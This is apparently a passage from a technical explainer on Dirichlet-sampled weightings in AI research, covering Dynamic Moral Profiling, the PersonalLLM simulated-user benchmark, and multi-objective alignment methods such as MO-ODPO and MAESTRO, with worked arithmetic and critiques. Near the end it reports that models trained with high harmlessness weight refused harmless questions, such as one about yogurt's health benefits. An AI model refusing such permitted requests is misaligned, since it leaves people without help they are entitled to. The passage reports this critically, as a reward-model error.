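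An undescribed step could explain the effect of *s* more naturally. One guess is that the researchers converted each topic's counts to proportions before adding them to the parameters, so that all of its comments together counted as a single mention. The topic's frequencies would then have 50% of the influence when *s* is 1, 9% when it is 10 and 2% when it is 50, which would fit the researchers' remark that a large *s* makes the method less sensitive to the topic. Another guess is that they centred each topic's Dirichlet on that topic's frequencies instead of the overall ones.

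The definition of the overall frequencies also makes *s* uncertain. A value's frequency is the number of comments that mention it divided by the total number of comments. A comment that cites both honesty and loyalty counts towards both, so the frequencies add up to the average number of values per comment, which need not be 1. If that average were 2 and nobody rescaled the frequencies, the setting labelled 10 would have an *s* of 20, and the five settings would be 2, 10, 20, 40 and 100. The mean weighting would stay the same, but the best-performing mixtures would have an effective number of about 15 instead of 9.

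The researchers may well have rescaled them, since the percentages they publish for the most common values are shares of all mentions. If they did not, their software probably gave no warning, because the usual way of sampling from a Dirichlet accepts any positive parameters.

The code would settle these questions, but it does not seem to be public. Russo and colleagues gave no link to code with the 2025 preprint, and the conference's page for their work has only the paper and a checklist. Anyone trying to reproduce the 8-point gap has to choose among these procedures, and a failure to reproduce it might only mean that they chose the wrong one.

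### People within a topic share one mixture

Under any of these procedures, the method as described has a single mixture for each topic, and every profile for that topic's dilemmas is a sample from it. Simulated people within a topic therefore have the same underlying weighting, and their profiles differ only because of random sampling.

This follows from the Dirichlet's purpose in the method, which Russo and colleagues describe as capturing how a dilemma's topic affects the values people invoke. They cite topic models as their inspiration, but topic models use the distribution differently. In an early 2001 version of their topic-model paper, Blei and colleagues contrast drawing from the Dirichlet once for a whole collection with drawing again for each document, as their model does. They also applied the model to film preferences, treating each viewer as a document and each film the viewer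 liked as a word, so every viewer had a separate mixture. The equivalent for moral dilemmas would be a separate draw for each commenter.

If a profile consists of *n* mentions and the topics' mixtures are random draws, the share of a profile's variance that comes from its topic is n/(n + s). With three mentions and an *s* of 10, the share is 3/13, or 23%. The other 77% comes from which values happen to turn up in the sample, so none of the variance comes from lasting differences between people.

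Averaging over many profiles removes most of the sampling noise but none of the variation from the topic's draw. Over 32 profiles of three mentions each, sampling noise in autonomy's average share has a standard deviation of about 2 points, compared with 7 for the topic's draw. If the topic of work drew a mixture dominated by loyalty, nearly all the answers about Tom would favor loyalty, and collecting more answers would not correct this. Because this variation remains after averaging, the reported gap of 5 points on divided dilemmas, already smaller than chance should produce, is even harder to reconcile with random draws for each topic.

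Sampling alone can produce disagreement about Tom's request. Suppose the mixture for work is 0.5 honesty, 0.3 loyalty and 0.2 care. Under those weights the lie scores −0.12, so anyone who applied them in full would refuse. But half of all three-mention profiles contain honesty at most once, and all of those favour the lie. The table gives the share of profiles that favour covering for Tom, counting the few exact ties as refusals. In the last column, each person has their own mixture, drawn from a Dirichlet with the same mean and an *s* of 10.

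| Mentions per profile | One shared mixture | A separate draw for each person |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 34% | 37% |
| 100 | 4% | about 30% |

Longer profiles drawn from a shared mixture all approach the same weighting, so the disagreement disappears. When each person's weighting is drawn separately, the disagreement settles close to its true level of 29%, because longer profiles show each person's weighting more accurately. In a profile of *n* mentions drawn from a shared mixture, the variance of a value's share is m_k(1 − m_k)/n, the same as in a Dirichlet with concentration *s* = *n* − 1. The number of mentions therefore determines how much simulated people in a topic disagree, just as *s* does for a population described by a Dirichlet. Three mentions correspond to a concentration of 2, which implies a very divided population, and ten correspond to 9.

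Giving each person a separate draw multiplies the variance of a value's count by (n + s)/(1 + s). When *s* is 10, the multiplier is 1.18 for three mentions, 1.82 for ten and 10 for a hundred. If the researchers used short profiles, separate draws would have made little difference to the spread of verdicts on any one dilemma.

The difference matters when a simulated person answers more than one question. Somebody who puts loyalty first would probably cover for Tom and also take a friend's side in a quarrel. Dynamic Moral Profiling samples new profiles for every dilemma, so nothing connects the answer about Tom to the one about the quarrel. Each member of a simulated jury or town would need one Dirichlet draw, used for every question.

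Data from the forum could show whether people differ in this lasting way. A researcher could take pairs of comments from different threads on the same topic and check whether the values they mention match more often when one person wrote both comments than when two people did. They should match more often if people have their own weightings, and equally often if everyone shares the topic's mixture. Russo and colleagues had already gathered commenters' posting histories to infer their demographics, although they removed usernames from the final dataset.

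### The missing control

The experiments do not show how much of the improvement depends on the human frequencies. Any varied list of values might stop the model from repeating the same verdict. Sampling the profiles from equal frequencies for all 60 values would test this. At an *s* of 10, these profiles would be about as concentrated as those from the human frequencies, with an effective number of values in a topic of 9.4 compared with 9.0. Only the choice of favoured values would change.

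If uniform profiles also reduced the gap to about 8 points, the forum's comments would have contributed little beyond the list of values, but if the gap stayed near the council's 22, the human frequencies would be essential. Uniform profiles might do well. If the 50 less common values are equally frequent, moving 19% of the weight would make the human average uniform, much less than the 65% that a random draw moves at an *s* of 10. So if the topics' mixtures were random draws, a uniform starting point might produce similar results.

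The unsuccessful profiles based on moral foundations are the study's closest thing to a control, but they changed the wording of the values, their frequencies and the concentration at the same time. With six equally common foundations, a topic's effective number at an *s* of 10 would be about 4 instead of 9. The failure of these profiles is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with the original 60 values at different frequencies.

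Shuffling the frequencies among the values would be a stricter test than making them uniform. Punctuality might get autonomy's 5.5%, while autonomy gets the frequency of a rare value. Shuffling keeps the concentration the same and removes only the information about which values people mention most. The test would need several shuffles, because a single shuffle might happen to favour values that suit the forum's dilemmas.

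Shuffling the mixtures among topics, so that dilemmas about weddings received the mixture for work, for example, would test whether the mixtures contain any information about their topics. The average gap should grow if the mixtures came from the topics' own comments and stay the same if they were random draws. One run of any of these controls would take about 52,000 answers, a fiftieth of what the test of concentration would need on the full dataset.

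## PersonalLLM: a simulated population of users

Dynamic Moral Profiling uses a sampled weighting to guide the language model's answer, but a sampled weighting can also represent the person who reads the answer. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) is a public test for chatbots that adapt to individual users, and it simulates those users by drawing weightings from a Dirichlet distribution. The chatbot never receives a user's weights and has to infer, from a few responses the user liked or disliked, what else that user would like.

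The aim here is to suit each person rather than to match the spread of preferences across a population. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a question on which 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other. Always giving the more popular response leaves 49% of people unhappy every time. Sampling the two responses in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A chatbot that has learned the user's preferences can avoid both problems, but testing one takes many users whose preferences the researcher knows.

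### How a simulated user chooses

Zollo and colleagues collected 37,919 prompts from existing datasets, removed the longest and randomly sampled 10,402 of the rest. Eight language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each answered every prompt. The researchers wanted eight good responses that people might rank differently, whereas most preference datasets pair a good response with a worse one. Ten publicly available reward models then scored every response.

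A simulated user's score for a response *y* to a prompt *x* is

R(x, y) = w_1 r_1(x, y) + w_2 r_2(x, y) + … + w_10 r_10(x, y),

where r_k is the score from reward model k and w_k is the user's weight on it. The user chooses the response with the highest total. The weights come from a symmetric Dirichlet, which has the same parameter for every reward model, so the mean weighting is 0.1 on each.

Suppose there are only three reward models, and two responses to someone who asks for a dinner idea. One response names a dish in a sentence, and the other gives a full recipe.

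| | Short response | Full recipe | Maya's weight | Leo's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Reward model B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Reward model C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Maya's total** | **1.88** | **1.04** | | |
| **Leo's total** | **0.70** | **1.42** | | |

Maya chooses the short response and Leo chooses the recipe. The arithmetic is the same as for Ana and Ben, but the weights here apply to reward models instead of values. Most of these models score a response's overall quality, so we can't tell from Maya's weight of 0.9 on model A whether she cares about brevity, honesty or any other particular value.

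The formula also limits which preferences the simulated users can have. If all ten reward models score one response above another, every user ranks them the same way, because non-negative weights cannot reverse a unanimous ordering. Drawing more users therefore cannot add a preference that none of the ten models reflects.

### Scores on different scales

Reward models learn from comparisons between responses, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores changes nothing. But when several models are combined, multiplying one model's scores can change which response a user prefers. If model A's scores were ten times as large, at 20 and 10, Leo's totals would be 2.50 for the short response and 2.32 for the recipe, so he would switch to the short response even though he gives model A a weight of only 0.1.

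Zollo and colleagues do not describe putting the ten sets of scores on a common scale. Their formula applies the weights directly to the scores, and *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which reused the dataset, describes the same calculation. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation would be a simple correction.

How much the scales matter depends on the total concentration, *s*. If one reward model's scores vary ten times as much as the others', it dominates a user when ten times its weight exceeds the other nine weights combined. At an *s* of 0.1, it dominates about 12% of users, compared with 10% if the scales were equal. At an *s* of 1, the figures are 23% and 8%. With a very high *s*, nearly all users would have close to equal weights, so that model would dominate nearly all of them.

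One of the ten models may also be scored in the wrong direction. It is a "cost" model from PKU-Alignment, and such models normally give higher scores to more harmful text. Zollo and colleagues treat higher scores as better and do not mention reversing this model's scores. If they did not reverse them, users who give this model most of their weight would tend to choose the most harmful of the eight responses, though all eight come from models with safety training.

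### Ten blocs of users

The researchers tried Dirichlet parameters of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. Each is the value for a single reward model, and there are ten models, so *s* is ten times that value. The other columns follow from the Dirichlet formulas.

| Parameter | *s* | Effective number of reward models | Users with over half their weight on one model | Users with over 90% on one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
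| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 99% | 82% |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 91% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 | 77% | 14% |

At the lowest setting, most users nearly copy one of the ten reward models, so the population forms ten blocs of roughly equal size. Zollo and colleagues noticed this clustering. Their main experiments used an *s* of 0.5, which loosens the blocs, but nine in ten users still give one reward model most of their weight. Even an *s* of 1 is far from a flat Dirichlet, whose effective number with ten weights is 5.5. Bose and colleagues call an *s* of 1 "near uniform", which refers to how similar the users' choices are rather than how evenly each user divides the weight.

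Zollo and colleagues simulated a database of 10,000 past users and had a small chatbot, Llama 3 8B, look up the 20 most similar to each new user and use responses those users had liked as examples. This worked slightly better than using the new user's own unrelated history. But at an *s* of 0.5, the database holds something like ten blocs, each with about a thousand users of broadly similar taste, so a close match should be easier to find than among 10,000 real people.

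Later researchers have used the parameter to adjust the difficulty, and none of them based its value on measurements of people. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness between users, simulated 100 users with a parameter of 0.001, chosen to produce "stronger preference bias". *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) used 2,000 users at each of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, as Bose and colleagues had done. At 0.001, *s* is 0.01 and about 98% of users give more than 90% of their weight to one reward model.

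### More varied than written personas

A common alternative is to describe a person in a sentence or two and ask a model which response that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues compared 1,000 of their users with personas drawn at random from PersonaHub, a large collection of such descriptions. The preprint reports 500 personas and the conference version reports 1,000, but both give the same approximate results.

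| | PersonalLLM users | Written personas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which one response wins a majority | About half | Nearly 90% |
| Prompts on which at least five responses win some votes | About 60% | About 30% |

The simulated users clearly disagree more than the personas, and their disagreement comes from the ten reward models. If ten equal blocs of users each picked one of the eight responses at random, some response would win a majority on fewer than 1% of prompts, and at least five different responses would get votes on about 94%. So the reward models rank the same response first far more often than chance would produce, though much less often than the personas do.

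The comparison favours PersonalLLM in that one reward model made all the personas' choices, with each description in its prompt, while the simulated users draw on ten reward models, including that one. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from using more scorers. Reward models may also be poor at adopting a persona. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven of them on opinion surveys and found that adding demographic descriptions to the prompt had only small effects and did not reliably bring their answers closer to those of the group described. A language model asked to play each person might have been a stronger baseline.

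Some of the variety may also have little to do with taste. In the example that Zollo and colleagues print from their dataset, the prompt is a request for five words that rhyme with "cat", and the eight responses are nearly identical lists of words such as "bat", "hat" and "mat". Two simulated users who choose different lists count as disagreeing just as much as two who differ over political advice. Across the whole dataset, however, some of the differences seem more meaningful. Preferences varied more on prompts containing words like "imagine", "opinion" or "poem" than on prompts beginning with "who", "when" or "where". The users also differed in how much they favoured educational content and disliked formality, and they did not all simply prefer longer responses.

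Still, the researchers did not ask people to choose among these responses, so we don't know how often a majority of real people would pick the same one. The greater variety of the simulated users therefore does not show that they are more realistic.

### The comparison with survey answers

Zollo and colleagues compared their simulated users with people on OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions about subjects such as science, politics and relationships. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which introduced the dataset, combines respondents' answers into a distribution for each question, using the survey's weights where available to correct for sampling bias. The representativeness score is 1 minus the average Wasserstein distance between the human and simulated distributions. This distance is larger when probability has to move further along the scale of answers, so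 moving it from "very worried" to "not at all worried" adds more than moving it to "somewhat worried".

The simulated users scored 0.839 against the US population as a whole. They scored higher than all four language models in the comparison for 59 of 60 demographic groups. The exception was people who had not finished high school, for whom OpenAI's ada scored 0.835 and the simulated users scored 0.832.

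These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because spread-out answers tend to score higher on this measure. For example, if people divide 20%, 40%, 30% and 10% over four ordered answers, a population answering at random would score 0.90, while one that always gave the most common answer would score 0.77. Similarly, in the published results, ada, a small early model, scored well above text-davinci-003, a much more capable model with post-training, for every group. Without a score for random answers, it is hard to tell how much of the 0.839 reflects agreement with people rather than variety alone. All four language models were also several years old by 2026.

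Reward models can also share a bias that a good overall score doesn't reveal. For each reward model, Elle ranked demographic groups by how closely the model matched their opinions. The rankings were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on OpinionQA. The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Three of the seven reward models in Elle's study were OpenAssistant models of the same types as three in PersonalLLM. If the other reward models in PersonalLLM share this bias, changing the weights will do little to correct it.

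Zollo and colleagues say that their users are not meant as "a high-fidelity depiction of human behavior" and list the users' realism as a limitation. They compare the test to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Telling 120 breeds of dog apart is not a realistic task, but methods that improved on ImageNet also improved in practice. By the same reasoning, methods that work on artificial users could work on real ones, and researchers can test whether they do.

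### Simulated users against real ones

Bose and colleagues provide an early check by testing the same methods on PersonalLLM and on real people. They trained one reward model on everyone's pooled choices and used it to predict which of two responses each person would prefer. Their own method learns a set of shared scores and fits each person's weights on those scores.

| | One model for everyone | A weighting for each person |
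|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, *s* = 0.01 | 86.4% | 93.8% |
| PersonalLLM, *s* = 0.1 | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| PersonalLLM, *s* = 1 | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| People in PRISM | 62.5% | 71.0% |

Even when PersonalLLM's simulated users are what Bose and colleagues call "very diverse", a model that ignores who is choosing predicts their choices correctly 86% of the time. For the real participants in PRISM, the collection of rated conversations, it is correct less than two thirds of the time. Part of the gap comes from the set-up. Each PersonalLLM comparison is between a user's favourite and least favourite of eight responses, and the simulated users' preferences never change. Half of these users also supplied 45 examples each for training, and the other half, who were new to the models, supplied nine each. PRISM participants supplied about four each. PersonalLLM suits this method particularly well because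 its users' preferences are weighted sums of a few scores. The gain of 8.5 points on PRISM suggests that such sums are also a useful approximation for people.

Researchers tested simulated users more directly in 2026. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that most work on personalisation uses artificial users or judges, which may bias the results or make systems look better than they are. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries, two years after the original study. Each participant talked to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant based on their profile.

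The simulation recovered the overall ranking of the chatbots, but its predictions matched people's individual judgments far less closely than people match their own when asked again. Compared with the real participants, the simulated ones also raised different topics, were much more alike, and were more influenced by the order in which responses appeared. So a simulated population could help a developer choose between two chatbots and still be a poor guide to what any particular person wants. Among the real participants, the chatbot fine-tuned on each person's own ratings did only marginally better than one fine-tuned on everybody's pooled ratings.

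Newer language models still differ from real users when they simulate them. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, had 24 simulators play users who wanted help with coding or writing. They grouped the conversations by user behaviour, such as how fully users specified a request or how they gave feedback, and compared the result with 5,000 real conversations for each task. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro differed from real users by 0.246 on coding, where it was the closest simulator, and by 0.466 on writing. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour came closer to real users than using either alone, which gives some support to building a population from several models.

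Both studies tested language models that write messages in a user's place, whereas PersonalLLM's users only choose among finished responses. A direct test would put the ten reward models' scores on a common scale, fit a weighting over the models to each of many real people's choices, and check how well it predicted that person's held-out choices. The fitted weightings would also show whether people divide into ten equal blocs and provide an estimate of *s*. With only a few choices per person, that estimate would need the same correction for noise as the citation counts from Tom's office.

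## Training one model on sampled weightings: from fixed Dirichlets to MAESTRO

PersonalLLM hides each user's weighting, so the chatbot has to infer what the user would like. Developers can instead give a chatbot the weighting and train it to answer accordingly. They usually pick a few broad objectives, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, and score each one with a separate reward model. The aim is a single model that serves every weighting, so that a user can change the trade-off without retraining.

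In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained such a model with a method called MAESTRO and asked it which animals a person could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, it listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it gave a similar list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

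### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

Most of these methods score a response with one reward model per objective and use a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. PersonalLLM's users choose responses by the same kind of sum. Training pushes the model towards responses with high totals.

Suppose there are four ways to handle the hunting question, with these invented scores:

| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
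|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| List with safety advice | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Vague warning | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The vague warning scores lower than the list with safety advice on both objectives, so no weighting makes it the best option. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that no other option dominates, which here are the other three. In research papers, each point on a front is usually a model's average scores over many prompts.

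The plain list has the highest weighted sum when harmlessness has a weight below about 0.29, refusal has the highest above about 0.73, and the list with safety advice has the highest in between. But maximizing a weighted sum can miss part of the front. If the list with safety advice scored only 0.5 on each objective, nothing in the table would dominate it, yet it would never have the highest weighted sum, because either the plain list or the refusal would always score at least 0.55. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) therefore adjusts the reward weights during training instead of keeping them fixed.

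A model could get around the gap by giving the plain list 55% of the time and refusing 45% of the time. Its average scores would be 0.56 and 0.55, which are higher than 0.5 and 0.5. Someone who wanted the moderate answer would never get it, but a plot of averages wouldn't show that.

The most direct way to cover the front is to train a separate model for each weighting, but this takes a lot of compute. Rewarded Soups needs less because it trains only one model per objective, then averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights. The intermediate trade-offs come from this averaging, not from training on them.

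### Drawing a weighting for every training prompt

Training a single model on many weightings avoids both problems. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, describe a simple version called MO-ODPO. For each training prompt, it does the following:

1. Draw a weighting from a Dirichlet distribution and round the weights to one decimal place.
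2. Write the weights at the start of the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3".
3. Have the model generate two responses.
4. Score both on each objective and add up the scores with the weights. The reward models see the original prompt without the weights.
5. Update the model so that the response with the higher total becomes more likely relative to the other. This last step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard way of training on pairs of responses.

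Suppose one response scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and the other scores 0.5 and 0.9. Under weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the first response wins by 0.75 to 0.62. If the draw had been 0.3 and 0.7, the second would have won by 0.78 to 0.55. Over thousands of prompts, the model can do well under both weightings only by using the weights given in the prompt.

The loop works with any distribution of weightings, but the distribution determines how often the model trains on each weighting. The table shows three symmetric Dirichlets for two objectives.

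| Parameters | *s* | One objective gets over 90% of the weight | Both get between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 41% of draws | 13% of draws |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 0.2% | 47% |

### Distributions chosen in advance

The early methods sampled weightings from a distribution that stayed fixed throughout training. Panacea (2024) sampled the simplex evenly but gave extra probability to the corners. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a flat Dirichlet and tested its method on two summarization datasets. Both methods put the weighting into the model's parameters. Panacea uses the weights to scale parts of small add-on matrices, while Conditional Language Policy, as *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, injects them into the attention layers. Wang and colleagues found that models that read the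 weighting from the prompt were particularly sensitive to the distribution used in training.

Gupta and colleagues confirmed this with MO-ODPO. They trained PaLM 2 models on two tasks, one balancing helpfulness against harmlessness and the other balancing a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the source. The best Dirichlet parameter was 1.0 per objective for the first task (*s* = 2) and 0.7 for the second (*s* = 1.4).

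Changing these settings caused opposite failures. With lower parameters on the first task, the model could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. With higher parameters on the summaries, it produced much the same trade-off whatever the weights. Gupta and colleagues say that choosing a suitable distribution easily avoids both failures, but the developer has to find one for each pair of objectives.

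Even with a tuned distribution, the weights may only weakly affect the model's responses. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information*, found that MO-ODPO's responses under different weightings often had overlapping scores. Their method, MI-EPO, draws a second weighting from the Dirichlet for each prompt and makes the model's response less likely under the second weighting. This increases the mutual information between weightings and responses, which measures how much can be inferred from a response about the weighting that produced it.

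The average weighted score rose from 0.82 to 1.01 on a safety task and from 0.64 to 0.68 on a general assistant task with two objectives. Xie and colleagues still chose the Dirichlet in advance, with a parameter of 0.5 per objective for the safety task and 1.0 for the assistant task. Their extra term rewards the model for answering differently under different weightings even when the answer should be the same, as when someone asks for 7 times 8. Its small coefficient probably limits the damage.

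*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Multi-Objective Control, which trains on eleven fixed weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, instead of using a Dirichlet. The method also penalises the model when its average rewards are far from the weights, so a model given the weighting (0.8, 0.2) should earn average rewards near 0.8 and 0.2. This makes the weights easier to interpret, but it can penalise a model that earns 0.9 on both objectives.

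The resulting model maintained its performance on randomly chosen weightings it had not been trained on. A grid therefore seems to be enough for two objectives, but for ten values a grid with the same spacing would have 92,378 points, which makes sampling hard to avoid.

### Why no fixed Dirichlet suits every pair

Lee and colleagues trained the same model under several fixed Dirichlets and found the same problem within one family of objectives. Parameters of (5, 5) worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, (5, 5) made the Pareto front collapse, so that changing the weights hardly changed the trade-off. Parameters of (0.5, 0.5) restored the front.

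This result could come from differences in the weights at which the best answer changes. In the hunting example, the answer changes at harmlessness weights of 0.29 and 0.73, so a model trained with (5, 5) regularly trains on all three responses. Now suppose a joke scores 1 for humour and 0 for helpfulness, while a full explanation scores 0 for humour and 4 for helpfulness. The joke is the better answer only when humour has a weight above 0.8, which happens in 2% of draws from (5, 5) and 30% of draws from (0.5, 0.5). A model trained with (5, 5) might therefore hardly learn to joke.

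Lee and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation loosely. They measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way, using responses from a model that had not yet been trained on either objective. On one dataset, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models agreed on only 26% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The humour and helpfulness reward models agreed on 38%. When objectives are strongly opposed, even weightings near the centre can give the model clear practice in choosing between them.

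### Training against the weightings served worst

MAESTRO changes the Dirichlet during training. It writes the weights into the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. An adversary, a second part of the training program, then adjusts the Dirichlet towards weightings under which the model scores poorly. The objective is

max over θ, min over a, of E[w_1 J_1(θ, w) + … + w_K J_K(θ, w)], with w ~ Dirichlet(a).

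Here θ is the model's parameters, and J_k(θ, w) is the model's average score on objective k when the prompt contains *w*. The adversary chooses the Dirichlet parameters *a* to minimize the expected score, and training adjusts θ to maximize it.

If the adversary instead picked the single worst weighting, training would concentrate there and jump elsewhere as soon as another weighting became worse. A Dirichlet spreads training over a neighbourhood of weightings and shifts more gradually.

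Each round begins with eight test prompts, each with its own weighting from the current Dirichlet. For parameter k, the adversary calculates

g_k = the average of (R_j − b) × (log w_jk − E[log w_k]),

and then replaces a_k with a_k × exp(−η g_k). R_j is the weighted score of response j, *b* is the average score in the batch, and η is a step size, usually 0.1. The second bracket is positive when draw j gave objective k more weight than usual on a log scale. If responses with more weight on humour score below average, g is negative for humour and its parameter rises, which makes such weightings more common.

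The adversary replaces each raw score with the response's smoothed rank in the batch, so that a reward model with larger scores doesn't dominate. The ranks lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5 for each objective.

Suppose the parameters for humour and helpfulness are (1, 1), MAESTRO's starting values. The expected logarithm of each weight is then exactly −1. The table shows the calculation for a batch of four, half the real batch size.

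| Humour weight | Humour standing | Helpfulness standing | R | R − b | Log humour weight + 1 | Log helpfulness weight + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | +0.14 | −1.30 | +0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | −0.09 | +0.08 | +0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.09 | +0.49 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.65 | +0.04 | +0.89 | −1.30 |

The average of R is 0.61. Multiplying the fifth column by the sixth and averaging gives −0.050 for humour, and using the last column instead gives +0.005 for helpfulness. The new parameters are exp(0.0050) = 1.005 for humour and exp(−0.0005) = 0.9995 for helpfulness. The model did best when humour had little weight, so the next draws give humour slightly more weight on average.

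One update has little effect, but the changes compound. BeaverTails, one of the datasets, has about 30,000 training prompts, or roughly 470 updates of 64 prompts each. If every update raised humour's parameter by 0.5%, it would finish at about 10.

After each update, MAESTRO clips every parameter to between 0.001 and 100. The lower limit is needed because the logarithms vary enormously when a parameter is close to zero, so a single batch could change the Dirichlet drastically. The upper limit stops the distribution from shrinking to a point. Even with both parameters at 100, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.035.

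The model is then trained on weightings sampled from the new Dirichlet. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, updates the model itself using the raw weighted rewards instead of the standings.

A low score can reflect conflict between the objectives rather than poor training. In the hunting example, the best possible response scores 1.0 when either objective has all the weight, but only 0.73 when harmlessness has a weight of 0.73. The adversary would keep returning to that weighting even though the model could not improve. Lee and colleagues find much lower weighted scores near the centre than at the corners, which they interpret as real conflict between the objectives. Measuring the shortfall from the best achievable score would separate conflict from poor training, but finding that best score would require a specialised model for each weighting.

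### What MAESTRO achieved

Lee and colleagues ran their experiments with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, on two collections of user requests, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, and on summaries of Reddit posts. They evaluated each two-objective model at eleven weightings and measured the front by its hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area between the front and a reference point with poor scores on both. A larger area is better. The table gives averages over five runs on BeaverTails, along with the resources used to train for harmlessness and helpfulness.

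| Method | Hypervolume, harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume, humour and helpfulness | Score at worst weighting, harmlessness and helpfulness | Score at worst weighting, humour and helpfulness | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 8.87 | 0.76 | 1.08 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 6.98 | 0.41 | 0.67 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 18.53 |
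| Panacea | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 4.55 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 20.12 |

Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its component models on mixed objectives. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores, rather than weights, in the prompt. Training a separate model for each of the eleven weightings took 101.94 GPU hours. Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO matched or beat those models, but show the comparison only in plots.

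MAESTRO lost this advantage on summaries. Its hypervolume was 1.478, compared with 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs, and Bone Soups did better at its worst weighting. The two reward models' scores for this task were almost independent, so there was little conflict for any method to balance.

MAESTRO differs from the other methods in how it trains the model and supplies the weights, as well as in using a moving Dirichlet. A better test of whether moving the Dirichlet helps is to compare MAESTRO with the same training under fixed parameters of (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) and (5, 5). On HH-RLHF, MAESTRO's advantage over these fixed settings was modest when the objectives were harmlessness and helpfulness, and much larger when they were humour and helpfulness. But all three fixed settings treated the objectives symmetrically. If weightings with more humour need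 more training, a fixed Dirichlet such as (3, 1) might recover some of the gain. MAESTRO's final parameters would suggest which values to try, but Lee and colleagues do not report them.

A reward model can also measure an objective incorrectly. On HH-RLHF, when harmlessness had a high weight, the trained models refused to answer harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a different harmlessness model penalised them. Adjusting the distribution of weightings cannot fix such an error.

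More recent work suggests that putting weights in the prompt may be a weak way to control a model. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) introduced LambdaMix, which trains a small set of extra parameters for each objective and mixes them according to the weights. It starts training at equal weights and gradually widens the range instead of sampling from a Dirichlet.

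On Qwen3.5-9B, changing the weights moved LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by 1.93, compared with 0.30 for a model given the weights in its prompt. The prompted model was the most responsive of the four alternatives that also took a weighting as input. Karouzos and Aletras did not test MAESTRO, whose adversary might have narrowed the gap.

### Practice weightings and people's weightings

MAESTRO's Dirichlet controls which weightings the model trains on and contains no information about people. If its parameters reached (10, 2) for humour and helpfulness, that would mean the model scored worst around weightings that favour humour. The same parameters would mean that most users favour humour only if someone had fitted the Dirichlet to people's weightings.

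After training, the weightings could come from a Dirichlet fitted to a population. Suppose a survey asks people to divide 100 points between humour and helpfulness, and the best-fitting parameters are (2, 6). The average weight on humour is 0.25, and *s* is 8. For each answer, software would draw a weighting from this distribution. If humour's weight came out at 0.31, the prompt would begin "Be 31% humorous, 69% helpful". Another population would need different draws but no new training. The weightings could instead come from a mixture or a list of real respondents, since the trained model would accept those just as well.

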